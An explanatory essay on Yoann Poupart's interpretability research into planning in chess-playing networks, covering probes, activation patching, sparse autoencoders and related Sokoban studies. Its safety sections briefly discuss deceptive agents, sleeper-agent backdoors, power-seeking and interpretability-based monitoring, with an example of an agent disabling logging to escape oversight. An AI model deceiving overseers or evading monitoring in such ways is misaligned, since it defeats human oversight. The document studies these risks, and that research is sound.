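# Yoann Poupart on interpreting planning in neural networks and why it matters for AI safety

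## Why Poupart studies planning, and why in chess engines

Yoann Poupart is a French doctoral researcher at LIP6, a computer science laboratory at Sorbonne University in Paris. They work on interpretability, the attempt to explain what a trained neural network computes between its input and output, and much of their work concerns networks that play chess. Before the doctorate, they were a visiting researcher at Fraunhofer HHI, a research institute in Berlin, where, according to *CV Yoann Poupart*, they worked on planning in models trained by reinforcement learning (a method in which a program improves by trial and reward).

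Planning here means working out a sequence of future steps and choosing the current one because of where the sequence leads. A chess player who gives up a knight to deliver checkmate two moves later is planning, but a spectator who sees only the sacrifice may think it is a blunder. People who supervise AI agents, programs that act with some independence towards a goal, can be in the spectator's position. Poupart's safety argument starts from how hard it is to supervise these agents.

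### The safety argument

Poupart makes the argument most fully in a short, undated doctoral proposal written with Nicolas Maudet, also of LIP6. The proposal is officially about systems of several interacting AI agents, but most of its reasoning also applies to a single agent.

In *Interpretability for Multi-Agent Systems Safety*, Poupart and Maudet begin with agency, which they define as planning and acting to achieve a goal. Agency lets a model carry out long and varied tasks. They connect it to empowerment, a theoretical quantity that is roughly the number of different states an agent could still bring about. An agent that can reach many states is capable, but no human supervisor could go through all its options one at a time, which makes oversight hard to scale. Poupart and Maudet add that agents pursue goals "with drive", which also makes them both more useful and harder to control.

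They then describe ways control can fail. Attackers can jailbreak a language model, bypassing its safety training. An agent can deceive, which they define as acting to maximise A while apparently aiming for B. They cite the 2024 "Sleeper Agents" experiments, in which a hidden behaviour that researchers had planted in language models survived later safety training. An agent can also seek power. In their account, this can arise without training for it, because having more options helps with almost any goal.

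Poupart and Maudet write that evaluating systems for these traits remains difficult. A model's internals carry the information it uses for its predictions, so an interpretability method that reads the internals could help people monitor several agents at once, automatically. It could also help people control those agents. Poupart and Maudet point to representation engineering, a family of methods that find a concept inside a network and then alter the network's internal numbers to strengthen or suppress it.

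Poupart and Maudet state all of these steps, most of them in a sentence or two with a citation, but they leave the reader to connect planning with deception. They mention planning in their definition of agency and again near the end, where they call interpreting it an open question. They discuss deception in a separate section. They never write that reading an agent's plan would expose its deception, although the proposal makes most sense as a safety project if something like that is true.

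One way to fill in the missing step is that an agent pursuing A while appearing to pursue B has to choose actions that serve A, so a supervisor who could read the future steps behind an action might see that they lead to A. This is plausible, but it requires identifying the agent's goal as well as its plan, and the same plan can serve different goals. Suppose a software agent has the task of speeding up a program, and its readable plan is to switch off the logging service. Logging may really be slowing the program down, but switching it off also prevents anyone from seeing what the agent does next. The supervisor has read the plan correctly and still does not know which aim it serves. To catch deception, the method would have to recover the goal, or at least enough of the later steps to tell the two aims apart, without anyone knowing the agent's real aim in advance.

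Poupart gives further motives in *About me*, where they put misuse first among their worries about AI in general, followed by the gap between the pace of capabilities and the pace of safety work, which they think is widening. In a footnote to the proposal, however, they set misuse aside as a matter for ethics and governance. The two statements are compatible, since the first describes a general outlook and the second limits the scope of a thesis. Still, plan-reading seems less directly useful against misuse, the worry Poupart ranks first. An agent that a criminal has instructed to commit fraud need not be hiding anything from the criminal, and whoever operates the agent decides whether anyone monitors it.

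In the home-page summary of an earlier blog post, "My Approach to AI Safety" (2 November 2023), Poupart argues that people should not play down "shortcoming" issues (apparently meaning problems that are close at hand), because leaving them unsolved will make alignment, the task of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend, much more complex. The summary also contains Poupart's strongest claim for interpretability, the conviction that it "will be the best tool for monitoring and control". The wording is softer in the later proposal, which cites work from 2024 and says interpretability "could be one of the best tools". In October 2024, introducing an article on auditing models under encryption, Poupart described interpretability and model evaluation as the most mature tools in AI safety.

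Poupart (2024) gives safety much less prominence in the chess research paper, *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, and justifies the work mainly by the need for transparency. Superhuman chess programs rely on opaque networks, and Poupart calls this unsustainable if users are to understand the systems that affect them, particularly where those systems make sensitive decisions. Safety comes up in one line under future work, where Poupart suggests using the internals of small models to explain the strategies of bigger ones. Connecting the chess experiments to deception or power-seeking therefore requires the argument from the proposal.

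### Where a chess engine does its planning

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is an open-source chess engine modelled on AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that showed a network could learn chess by playing against itself. Gary Linscott, who co-wrote the rival engine Stockfish, started the project by adapting an existing Go program, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Leela Chess Zero*. The engine consists of a neural network and a search.

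The network takes in a position, which in the version Poupart describes in the chess paper means the current board and the seven boards before it. It produces three outputs: a probability for each possible next move (the policy), the estimated chances of a win, a draw and a loss, and an estimate of how many moves the game has left. The network produces all three in one pass, without trying out any moves.

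The second part, Monte Carlo tree search, does try out moves. It builds a tree of possible continuations from the current position. In each round the search goes down the tree, taking at every position the move with the highest score, until it arrives at a position that the network has not yet evaluated. The network evaluates that position, and the result updates the estimates for all the moves on the way there. The score of a move $a$ in a given position is

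$$\text{score}_a = Q_a + c\,P_a\,\frac{\sqrt{N_{\text{total}}}}{1 + N_a}$$

$Q_a$ estimates how good the move is, based on the evaluations made so far further down the tree. $P_a$ is the probability the network initially gave the move. $N_a$ is the number of times the search has tried the move, $N_{\text{total}}$ is the sum of these counts over all the moves, and the constant $c$ sets the weight of exploration. The second term is large for moves that the network gave a high probability and the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks each time the search tries the move again.

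An invented example shows how the two terms affect the choice of move. Suppose the constant is 2, and the network gives move A a probability of 0.6 and move B a probability of 0.1. The search has tried A eight times, with an average result of 0.2, and B once, with a result of 0.35. The square root of the nine total visits is 3. Move A then scores 0.2 + 2 × 0.6 × 3/9 = 0.6, and move B scores 0.35 + 2 × 0.1 × 3/2 = 0.65. The search tries B next, although the network gave it only one-sixth of A's probability. The network's probabilities guide the search, but the average results and visit counts can outweigh them.

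In training, Leela plays games against a copy of itself, and its developers then adjust the network so that the policy predicts the statistics of the search and the value estimate predicts the results of the games. Because the network is trained to guess in one pass what a search would conclude, training may favor working out future moves internally. This is an inference from the training method, not a finding, but it explains why researchers would look for planning in the network.

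Planning might thus happen in two places, the search and the network. Poupart and Maudet write in the proposal that the planning of such agents comes mostly from the search, and they complain that existing studies examine only the network. Yet the search is easier to read, because its tree consists of ordinary chess moves with visit counts, which a programmer can print out. The printout doesn't explain why the network favoured one branch over another. The network might also perform look-ahead, computing future moves internally and using them to choose the present one. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur, Georgiev and colleagues, 2024) reports evidence that it does so in certain positions.

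### How to read a network's activations

Activations are the numbers a network computes internally while it processes an input. One of the Leela networks that researchers have studied is a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and it treats each of the 64 squares roughly as a language model treats a word. It has 768 numbers per square after each of its 15 layers, for a total of 49,152 unlabeled numbers per layer.

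A linear probe tests whether a layer's activations contain a particular piece of information, such as whether the king is in check. A researcher collects thousands of positions, labels each one "check" or "no check", and records the layer's activations for each. They then train a simple classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and predicts "check" if the total is high enough. If it predicts accurately on new positions, the activations contain the information in a form that simple arithmetic can extract.

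The probe's simplicity matters because a more powerful probe might work out the answer for itself, and its success would then reveal little about the network under study. Poupart warns of this in an unfinished blog draft, *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead* (2024), and recommends controls such as running the same probe on a network with random weights. Poupart used a related comparison in *TDHook* (2025), the paper on their second software library. They trained linear probes on an agent that balances a simulated double pendulum, to see which layers carry information about the agent's next action, and compared them with a baseline probe that received only the raw observations. Probes on the policy network did best, as expected. Probes on the value network, which estimates how well things are going and never outputs an action, still beat the baseline in the earlier layers, but in the last layers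 the probe overfitted its training data.

A probe can find only what the researcher has thought to label. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, works without labels. It is a small network that learns to rewrite a set of activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Researchers call these entries features. If $h$ stands for the original activations, $\hat h$ for the reconstruction and $f$ for the list of feature strengths, training minimises on average

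$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many features at once, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Researchers hope that a feature which is rarely active will represent something specific. To identify it, they look at the boards on which the feature is strongest and try to name what those boards have in common, such as a threatened rook. The training procedure does not guarantee that the name is accurate. Poupart's variant, the contrastive sparse autoencoder, learns from pairs of good and worse continuations from the same position, with the aim of bringing out features related to plans.

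### Chess as a test case

Chess suits this work for several reasons. The engines are superhuman, so people can learn from them. Chess players also have an old and precise vocabulary for what matters in a position, which gives researchers concepts to probe for. In the chess paper, Poupart relies on earlier research on AlphaZero, which found that linear probes could read traditional concepts such as attacks and material advantage from the network. *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* also quotes Jenner and colleagues' point that programmers know how to write a chess engine by hand and therefore know what kind of reasoning to look for in a network that plays the game. That makes chess a compromise between toy problems and the largest language models.

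Poupart is most enthusiastic about the range of networks available. The Leela project has published models with different architectures, sizes and numbers of layers, along with many checkpoints (copies saved at successive stages of training). In the blog draft, Poupart calls this "a true drosophila" for interpretability researchers, after the fruit fly that geneticists have studied for more than a century. Poupart proposes a study of the whole collection to see how learned features vary with network size and training time. Few makers of commercial AI systems publish anything comparable. Other researchers also use games to study planning, and *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Poupart, Beynier and Maudet, 2025) mentions this line of research.

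To make these networks easier to study, Poupart wrote lczerolens, a software library whose first version dates from February 2024. It loads Leela models into PyTorch, the standard toolkit for neural networks, so researchers can record activations, run probes or intervene in the computation. According to its documentation, the current version is 0.4.0, from 2026. By then the library no longer depended on a single interpretability package. Users can pair it with any of four, including Poupart's own TDHook, according to lczerolens' *Getting Started*. Poupart still marks the section with tutorials and the programming reference as unstable and under construction.

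The lczerolens library is still close to a one-person project. In Ecosyste.ms' snapshot of its code repository, Poupart had opened all 33 recorded issues and submitted 62 of the 65 proposed code changes, and the package had about 400 downloads in a month. Poupart's blog draft was meant to reproduce the look-ahead experiments with lczerolens, but the sections for the reproductions are empty.

In an example from the TDHook paper, Poupart took a position in which Black can force checkmate in two moves and gave it to a chess network with the same kinds of output as Leela's. They then computed a saliency map, which shows how sensitive an output is to each part of the input. For the best move, the map gave positive values to the attacking rook and to the bishop that will protect it, and a negative value to the enemy king. Poupart reads this as a reflection of the mating sequence: the rook gives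 check, the king steps aside, and the rook delivers mate under the bishop's protection. But the map only marks pieces, and Poupart, who knew the solution, supplied the order of the moves. They concede that the predictive power of saliency is limited, and in the paper's impact statement they warn that users without rigour or expertise may over-interpret such results. They also warn there that people may use interpretability to get round a model's safety measures, which echoes the worry about misuse on the About page.

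### Jenner's doubt

Erik Jenner, the first author of the look-ahead paper, is more reserved than Poupart about what researchers can learn from chess. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, the post that announced the paper, Jenner judged the results "only mildly useful for AI safety", and in the discussion beneath it he gave reasons why they might not generalise. Look-ahead is unusually useful in chess, and it may matter less in at least some of the domains where people would want to understand a model's thinking. Chess also has an extremely simple world with clearly defined states and moves. Because researchers know that world completely, they know roughly what to search for inside the network, and Jenner expects networks that model the real world to be much messier. Finally, researchers can use engines far stronger than Leela's network alone to find the correct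 reason for a move, whereas in a realistic case there might not be a single example where anyone knows for certain why the AI acted.

Poupart does not answer Jenner in the papers or the blog draft, but they contain material for a reply. Poupart presents Leela as a testbed, and a testbed can be useful for developing tools even if the findings apply only to Leela. The tools are not tied to chess. A contrastive sparse autoencoder needs activations from better and worse continuations, which other tasks can also provide if someone can tell which continuations are better. TDHook accepts any PyTorch model, and Poupart has applied it to images, text and the simulated pendulum as well as to chess. Chess can also be studied in language models. In a February 2024 project, Poupart trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on games that Stockfish had played against itself, and reported that it played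 decently without search.

This reply answers some of Jenner's points better than others. The known answers in chess are useful while a method is unproven, because researchers can notice when it gives a wrong result. Researchers could also use the many Leela checkpoints to test how look-ahead depends on a network's size and training. But the reply does not address Jenner's first point, that look-ahead may be less common elsewhere. Being able to run the same software on other networks is not evidence that those networks plan. Fruit flies became useful to medicine because they share many genes with people. The corresponding claim that chess engines and other AI agents plan by similar internal means still needs evidence from outside chess.

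## Whether a chess network looks ahead and pursues a goal

Saying that a chess engine plans can mean three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. It can mean that the engine searches, building a tree of continuations and picking a move from it. It can mean that the neural network, running once and without a tree, represents future moves and uses them to choose the current one. Or it can mean that the network pursues a goal, such as winning.

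Leela's programmers wrote its search, so anyone can confirm that it searches by reading the code. To show that the network itself looks ahead, researchers have to do more work. They must show that its activations contain information about future moves, which a probe can do, and that its choice of move depends on this information, which requires changing the activations and watching the output. Showing that the network has a goal is harder still, because a network that has learned to copy the results of a search will mostly play winning moves whether or not anything inside it represents winning. Researchers would have to find what the network uses to rank outcomes and show that altering it changes what the network plays for. They would also need positions in which winning and some close substitute, such as collecting material, require different moves.

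### How Jenner and colleagues chose their positions

Poupart's discussion of look-ahead relies on *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. Jenner and colleagues switched off the tree search and studied the network alone, a transformer with about 109 million parameters. The network still plays strongly when it chooses each move in a single pass, with a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

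They wanted positions in which look-ahead was likely to matter, so they started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a recorded best continuation. They removed every puzzle that a smaller, weaker Leela network could also solve, since rules of thumb might be enough to solve those. They also removed the puzzles that the main network got wrong, because they would not have known which line to look for inside it. About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5%. This selection favours sacrifices. In 83% of these puzzles the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, compared with 47% before filtering. The results therefore describe sharp tactical positions. Jenner wrote in a comment on the post announcing the paper that the mechanisms seemed much less common in random positions.

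### Activation patching in one position

In one of the puzzles, White gives up a knight on g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White then mates by moving a rook to h4. Jenner and colleagues count each side's turn separately, so the rook move is the third. If the network looks ahead, its activations for h4 should affect its choice of the knight move, even though no rook is on h4 yet.

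Activation patching tests this by replacing some activations in one run with those from another. The researchers first run the network on the original puzzle (the clean run) and record the probability of the knight move. They then make a small change on h6, a square on the same file as h4, run the network again (the corrupted run) and save its activations. Finally, they rerun the original puzzle, but at one layer they overwrite the activations for a single square, such as h4, with those saved from the corrupted run, and let the network finish its calculation. If the probability of the knight move falls sharply, the network's preference for that move depended on information in the h4 activations.

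The change to the board has to be small but important, since a large change would disturb the whole network. Jenner and colleagues used a program to try many small random changes and keep those that strongly affected the main network's preferred move but hardly affected a weaker network's output. The swap then involves a detail that only the main network detects.

In the early layers, swapping h6 had the largest effect, as one would expect, because nothing else differed between the two boards. In the middle layers h4 became important, and in the late layers g6, where the knight lands. The same progression appeared on average across the whole set of puzzles. Jenner and colleagues measured the effects in log odds, which for a move with probability $p$ are

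$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

At layer 10, swapping the third move's destination square lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, which would take a move from a probability of 50% to about 13%. The largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares with no special role averaged 0.55, which would take the same move from 50% to about 37%.

### An attention head and a probe

Jenner and colleagues then asked how information gets from h4 to g6. A transformer moves information between squares through attention heads, and each head assigns a weight to every pair of squares, 4,096 weights in all. One head in the twelfth layer often gave a large weight to the link from the third move's square to the first move's. When the researchers set that weight to zero, which is called ablation, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, enough to lower a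 move's probability from 50% to 18%. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had much less effect.

An effect of that size from one number is striking, but the effect was smaller in most puzzles. In Daniel Filan's interview *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, Jenner said the effects tended to be large where they appeared, but that some puzzles showed none even after filtering.

The remaining evidence comes from a probe that predicts where the third move will land. It is slightly more complex than a linear probe, because it scores pairs of squares by combining their activations. It was right 92% of the time after layer 12. The same kind of probe, trained on a copy of the network with random weights, was right only 15% of the time, so the higher accuracy depended on what the network had learned. Jenner told Filan that if the probe had been the only evidence, any claim about the network's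 mechanism would have been worrying. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses a different control, varying the probe's size. A probe that solved the task itself should improve as it gets larger, but the larger probes were not consistently better.

Poupart relies on earlier AlphaZero research by Thomas McGrath and colleagues at DeepMind, which used probing to trace how a concept such as check emerges during training or from layer to layer. Whether the king is in check is a fact about the present board. Jenner and colleagues point out that the AlphaZero study did not analyse look-ahead.

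### Poupart's reading

Poupart accepts the central result, writing in the draft *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead* (29 December 2024) that the network "somehow encodes future lines of play". Much of the draft's value is in its cautions about method.

An attention head both selects the squares from which to take information and computes what to pass on, but a picture of its weights shows only the selection. From a large weight between h4 and g6, researchers can therefore infer that information moves between the squares, but not what that information is. The ablation shows that it matters to the network's choice of move. Probes may pick up correlations in the data, so besides the random network Poupart recommends control tasks, in which the probe has to learn arbitrary labels. A probe that succeeds at those can learn almost anything, so its success on real labels is only weak evidence about what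 the network represents.

Poupart also distinguishes two uses of patching. Putting corrupted activations into a clean run shows whether a component was necessary, and putting clean activations into a corrupted run shows whether it held sufficient information. The experiment on h4 tests necessity, so it does not show that restoring h4 alone would bring the knight move back.

Poupart overstates the evidence at one point, writing that look-ahead predicts a line of moves "taking into account the opponent's best response". Jenner and colleagues found no comparable effect when they patched the square of the opponent's reply, and they were unsure why. The reply may have been obvious in these puzzles. Poupart makes a better-supported claim under the heading "Still Fuzzy", that it is unclear whether the network considers one line or also rules out others. Jenner distinguishes look-ahead from search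 in the same way, since a network might examine one promising line and, if that line fails, fall back on a safe move without comparing alternatives.

### Later tests on Leela

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, examined this question using 609 puzzles in which the network was split between two good first moves, each with its own follow-up. Patching the follow-up square of one line often raised the probability of the other line's first move, as one would expect if the network compares the two lines. Jenner had seen a hint of this in a few hand-made positions, where interfering with one of two winning moves left the network's evaluation high but interfering with both lowered it.

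Cruz also probed for moves further ahead, the fifth and seventh, which are the player's own third and fourth. The probe was less accurate for later moves, and for the seventh it was weak but still better than on a random network. The results varied greatly by puzzle type. The head that Jenner and colleagues singled out mattered most in lines ending in checkmate, while another head mattered more in other lines.

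A commenter on Jenner's post raised an objection that neither study rules out. The network may have learned to recognise patterns several moves long, such as the knight sacrifice. That pattern works only if the rook can use h4, so damaging the activations for h4 would disrupt the recognition even if the network had calculated nothing. Jenner replied that memorised patterns and general calculation lie on a continuum, and put Leela somewhere in the middle because the same attention heads seem to serve many different positions. Cruz concedes that the experiments cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. The difference may not matter to someone who only wants to read the next few moves in a familiar kind of position, but it matters in unfamiliar positions, where a stored pattern may give the wrong answer and a calculation could still give the right one.

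A more direct problem for plan-reading is that the network can work out a line and then not play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) work at Fraunhofer HHI, where Poupart had been a visiting researcher. For *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, they fed each layer's activations straight to the network's output stage to see which move it would choose if it stopped there. In 8,648 puzzles, selected much as Jenner and colleagues had selected theirs, a middle layer had the right move but the final output did not. These "forgotten" puzzles still showed all the signs of look-ahead. A probe read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, against 90% in solved puzzles, and patching that move's square again had an outsized effect.

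Sandmann and colleagues attribute the forgotten solutions to a learned preference for safe play. Most of these solutions were sacrifices, and in 68.3% of cases the network played a quiet move instead. When the researchers altered the activations so that the network put less weight on the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led the network to solve 519 it had missed and miss 129 it had solved. The search that supplies Leela's training targets would have put 93.1% of its visits on the correct move, so the training objective was not the cause. With enough search, the full engine also finds these moves. But a monitor that read only the network's middle layers would have predicted a sacrifice that the network did not choose.

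### Plans in networks that play Sokoban

Leela's network learned from the results of a search, so it had something plan-like to imitate. Researchers have found stronger evidence of planning in a network that learned to play the puzzle game Sokoban by trial and reward, without search or a built-in model of the game. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them back, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

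In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) set three conditions for planning: the agent must form plans, evaluate them by their predicted consequences, and act on them. They trained linear probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would step onto it or push a box off it, and in which direction it would next do so. The probes did far better than baseline probes given only the board. The predicted directions traced routes from boxes to targets, and they became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait before moving.

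Bush and colleagues then used the probes to change the agent's plan. In levels with a short and a long route, they added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations along the short route, and pointed the agent towards the long one. Depending on the layer, the agent took the long route in 90% to 99% of trials, compared with about 30% when they added random directions of similar size. Redirecting a box worked less often, in 56% to 81% of trials. Jenner had told Filan that he wanted a similar experiment for Leela, one that makes the network choose a particular other move rather than only disrupting its best one, but that he had no such result. The evidence that the Sokoban agent evaluates its plans is weaker, and consists largely of examples in which it drops a blocked route for a longer one. Bush and colleagues leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

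In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found a way to read the plan in this type of network without a probe. The network's memory consists of channels, each a grid with one number per board square. Many channels stand for a direction, and a high number in a "right" channel means a box on that square will go right. The researchers worked out from the weights how the network extends paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and how it erases a path that runs into a wall. Clearing the stored contents of the 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while clearing 37 other channels lowered it by 10.5%.

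Their results also support Poupart's warning about probes. The earlier Sokoban probes put weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan. Researchers who used a probe to change the agent's own movement succeeded 20.7% of the time, compared with 53.2% when they changed the path channels directly.

AI agents can now do some of this research. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave teams of AI agents the trained Sokoban network and the question Bush and colleagues had asked, but not the findings of that earlier study. The teams recovered 75.8% of those findings on average. They did best at probing, had more trouble with interventions, and missed that the network plans from both ends.

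### Whether any of these networks has a goal

Jenner thinks Leela is unlikely to store its objective in one compact place, and so considers the Leela results "only mildly useful" for safety. Much of the worry about learned search concerns networks that do store it that way, because changing the stored objective would direct the same search toward a different one. Jenner expects any search inside Leela to be specific to chess and to rely on many rules of thumb.

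A reader of the post answered that this might not matter. If researchers could read the future actions that justify an AI's present ones, they could tell whether it was planning a coup, whether or not it had an explicit goal inside it. This is close to the step that Poupart and Maudet leave unstated in their proposal. Jenner agreed in part, but did not think the experiments would have revealed it if Leela were pursuing some other objective that usually coincides with winning. With a lot more work, researchers might be able to detect this in Leela.

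The forgotten puzzles complicate the idea that the network simply tries to win. Sandmann and colleagues used the network's own value estimate to compare the position after the correct move with the position after the move it had chosen. In 97.0% of cases, the estimate gave the correct move better winning chances, so the network's choices do not always follow its own estimate of who will win. A habit of playing safe explains this well enough that it is not a sign of a rival goal.

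None of Poupart's published work tests whether a network has a goal. Poupart's CV lists a project from September 2023 on "failure modes of predictive agents", which included "goal-directedness training" and led to a workshop presentation, but there is no known paper by Poupart from it. The project's mentor, Chan Bae, co-authored *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024). Poupart is not an author of that paper, but the similar subject suggests that it may be connected to the project. The paper examines why models trained to predict behaviour can fail when used as agents. One reason is that such a model chooses actions as if its later actions will be poor, which makes it too cautious. Retraining the model on its own actions fixes this. The paper's abstract describes no method for finding a goal inside a network.

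The boldest claim about goals comes from Taufeeque and colleagues, who call their Sokoban network a mesa-optimizer, meaning a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. In an early talk, *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks*, Garriga-Alonso, a co-author of both Sokoban studies, had called planning the most likely source of existential risk without human intervention and proposed testing whether networks really acquire long-term goals. Taufeeque and colleagues say they now have an example. They argue that the network's path channels act as a learned measure of value. Targets feed positive numbers into a path, obstacles feed in negative ones, and the network chooses the stronger path. This measure differs slightly from the training reward, which included a small penalty for every step, because the channels do not record a path's length. The network tends to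 choose short paths only because they connect first, and the researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two paths.

This is better evidence of a goal than anyone has for Leela, because it identifies what the network uses to choose between routes. But the targets were visible on the board, and the researchers already knew that the agent's task was to fill them. They did not have to discover an unknown goal or distinguish it from others that would produce the same moves.

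## Poupart's method for finding the concepts behind a plan

The researchers who read plans from the Sokoban network knew that a plan would be a route for each box. Chess plans have no standard form. A player may give up a pawn to open a file, or provoke a small weakness that matters much later. Nobody has a complete list of such ideas on which to train probes. In June 2024, Poupart proposed the contrastive sparse autoencoder (CSAE) to find them without a list. Poupart argues that most existing methods use the activations from a single position and so cannot explain reasoning that takes several steps.

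### Concepts that extend over several moves

Poupart's starting idea comes from *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, in which Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for chess knowledge in AlphaZero that people might not yet have. They distinguish static concepts, which appear in a single state, from dynamic concepts, which appear in a sequence of states. For a car, being on the highway is a static concept and accelerating is a dynamic one.

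One of their chess examples shows why the sequence matters. A grandmaster wanted to put a bishop on e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, where a black pawn could attack it by advancing to h6, and then retreated to e3. The bishop ends up on the same square either way, but the pawn's advance weakens the black king's defences. A few moves later, this makes a queen sacrifice work that would lose if the pawn were still on h7.

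To find such concepts, Schut and colleagues ran AlphaZero's tree search and compared the line it chose with lines that it had rated lower or visited less often. They then looked for a direction $v$ in the network's activations that satisfied, at every step $t$,

$$v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-}$$

where $z_t^{+}$ stands for the activations $t$ steps into the chosen line and $z_t^{-}$ for those at the same depth in a rejected one. The product measures how strongly the concept is present, so the chosen line must always contain at least as much of it. For ideas that a good line avoids, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality. They left out pairs of lines that the search had rated about equally, since the choice between those was arbitrary.

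A direction can fit one position by accident, so Schut and colleagues also tested whether each candidate concept could be taught. They took an earlier copy of AlphaZero that seldom agreed with the final version in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates. In the journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), four grandmasters studied AlphaZero's solutions to puzzles built from the surviving concepts. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles beforehand and 24 of 51 new ones afterwards. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, because the sample was tiny and studying the solutions may just have primed the players to look for counterintuitive moves.

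They also ran a causal test, though on concepts that people had already labelled. Pushing the activations towards a concept's direction could make AlphaZero solve more puzzles on that theme, and the directions that were most accurate on unseen positions helped most.

### How the contrastive sparse autoencoder works

Schut and colleagues solve a separate mathematical problem for every concept. Poupart wanted to learn a whole dictionary at once, as a sparse autoencoder does, but from pairs of trajectories. Each pair starts from one root position, $s_0$. Poupart generates a good trajectory and a worse one, takes a position from each at the same depth $t$, and runs the network on all three positions. They then join the root's activations to those of each later position:

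$$h^{+} = [h(s_0);\, h(s_t^{+})] \qquad h^{-} = [h(s_0);\, h(s_t^{-})]$$

The semicolon joins two lists of numbers end to end. Both combined lists have the same first half, so any difference between them comes from the later positions.

The autoencoder rewrites each list as a set of feature strengths, and Poupart divides its dictionary of features into two parts. The common features, $c$, should describe what the two trajectories share, mainly the root position. The differentiating features, $d$, should describe how they differ, and Poupart expects to find planning concepts among these features.

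Several penalties push the features into these roles. Two are the reconstruction and sparsity penalties of an ordinary sparse autoencoder. An additional pair of the same kind makes the common features reproduce the root's activations on their own. Poupart's main addition is the contrastive loss, averaged over the training data:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrast}} = \lVert c^{+} - c^{-} \rVert_1 + \lVert d^{+} \odot d^{-} \rVert_1$$

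The first term sums the absolute differences between the common features of the two trajectories. The second multiplies each differentiating feature's strength in the good trajectory by its strength in the worse one and sums the products, so it is zero if no differentiating feature is active in both. Finally, a linear classifier predicts from the $d$-features alone which kind of trajectory they came from. Its errors count towards the total loss, which pushes $d$ to carry that information.

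Suppose there are two features of each kind. The good trajectory gives $c^{+} = (2, 0)$ and $d^{+} = (3, 0)$, and the worse one gives $c^{-} = (1, 0)$ and $d^{-} = (1, 2)$. The common features differ by 1 and 0, which adds 1 to the loss. The products of the differentiating features are 3 × 1 = 3 and 0 × 2 = 0, which adds 3, so the contrastive loss is 4. Training could reduce it to zero by raising the worse trajectory's first common feature to 2 and lowering its first differentiating feature to 0, so that $d^{-} = (0, 2)$.

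A loss of zero would not prove that the $d$-features represent plans. Suppose one feature responds to a white pawn on e4 and another to a white pawn on e3, and the pawn ends up on e4 in the good trajectory and on e3 in the worse one. The features never overlap, as the loss requires, but they only record where the pawn is. The classifier rules out few such features. If the player loses a queen in the worse trajectory, a feature for "a queen down" will separate the two trajectories very well, but it describes the result of bad play, not the idea behind good play.

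The method also addresses a different question from the look-ahead experiments, in which Jenner and colleagues tested whether the network, given only the present position, already represents a future move. Poupart plays the moves out first and then runs the network on the resulting positions. Since the root's activations are identical in both halves of a pair, they cannot explain any difference in $d$. The network's input also includes the seven previous boards, so after a short trajectory it includes the moves just played. A CSAE might therefore help to explain why one line is better than another once someone has supplied both, but it does not show which line the network represented at the root. To use it on an AI agent, a supervisor would first need a list of candidate plans.

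Poupart also cannot simply rely on the evidence of look-ahead from Jenner and colleagues, because they studied a transformer and the CSAE paper concerns a convolutional Leela network. Convolutional networks build up a representation of the board from small neighbouring areas.

### How Poupart chose the good and worse trajectories

Poupart describes the aim as interpreting the network in combination with the tree search. Yet the trajectories did not come from a tree search. Poupart scored each possible move $a$ in a position $s$ with

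$$U(s,a) = \alpha V + \beta M + \gamma P$$

where $V$ is the network's estimate of the position after the move, $M$ is an adjustment based on how many moves the game has left, $P$ is the probability that the network gives the move, and the three Greek letters are weights. Unlike Leela's real search, this rule does not use visit counts, and it looks only one move ahead at each step. Schut and colleagues, by contrast, used the statistics of a full search. Whatever the CSAE features reveal, then, they reveal it about the network and a simple scoring rule.

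To set the weights, Poupart played matches between different versions of the rule and the network's raw policy, using four checkpoints of one network. All eight versions reported in the paper did worse than the raw policy on average. The best, which gave equal weight to $V$ and $P$ and ignored $M$, had an average score of −0.05, and the others ranged from −0.36 to −0.55. The best version scored −0.15 with the strongest checkpoint. So the trajectories the paper calls optimal are probably no better than those the network would produce by always playing its first choice.

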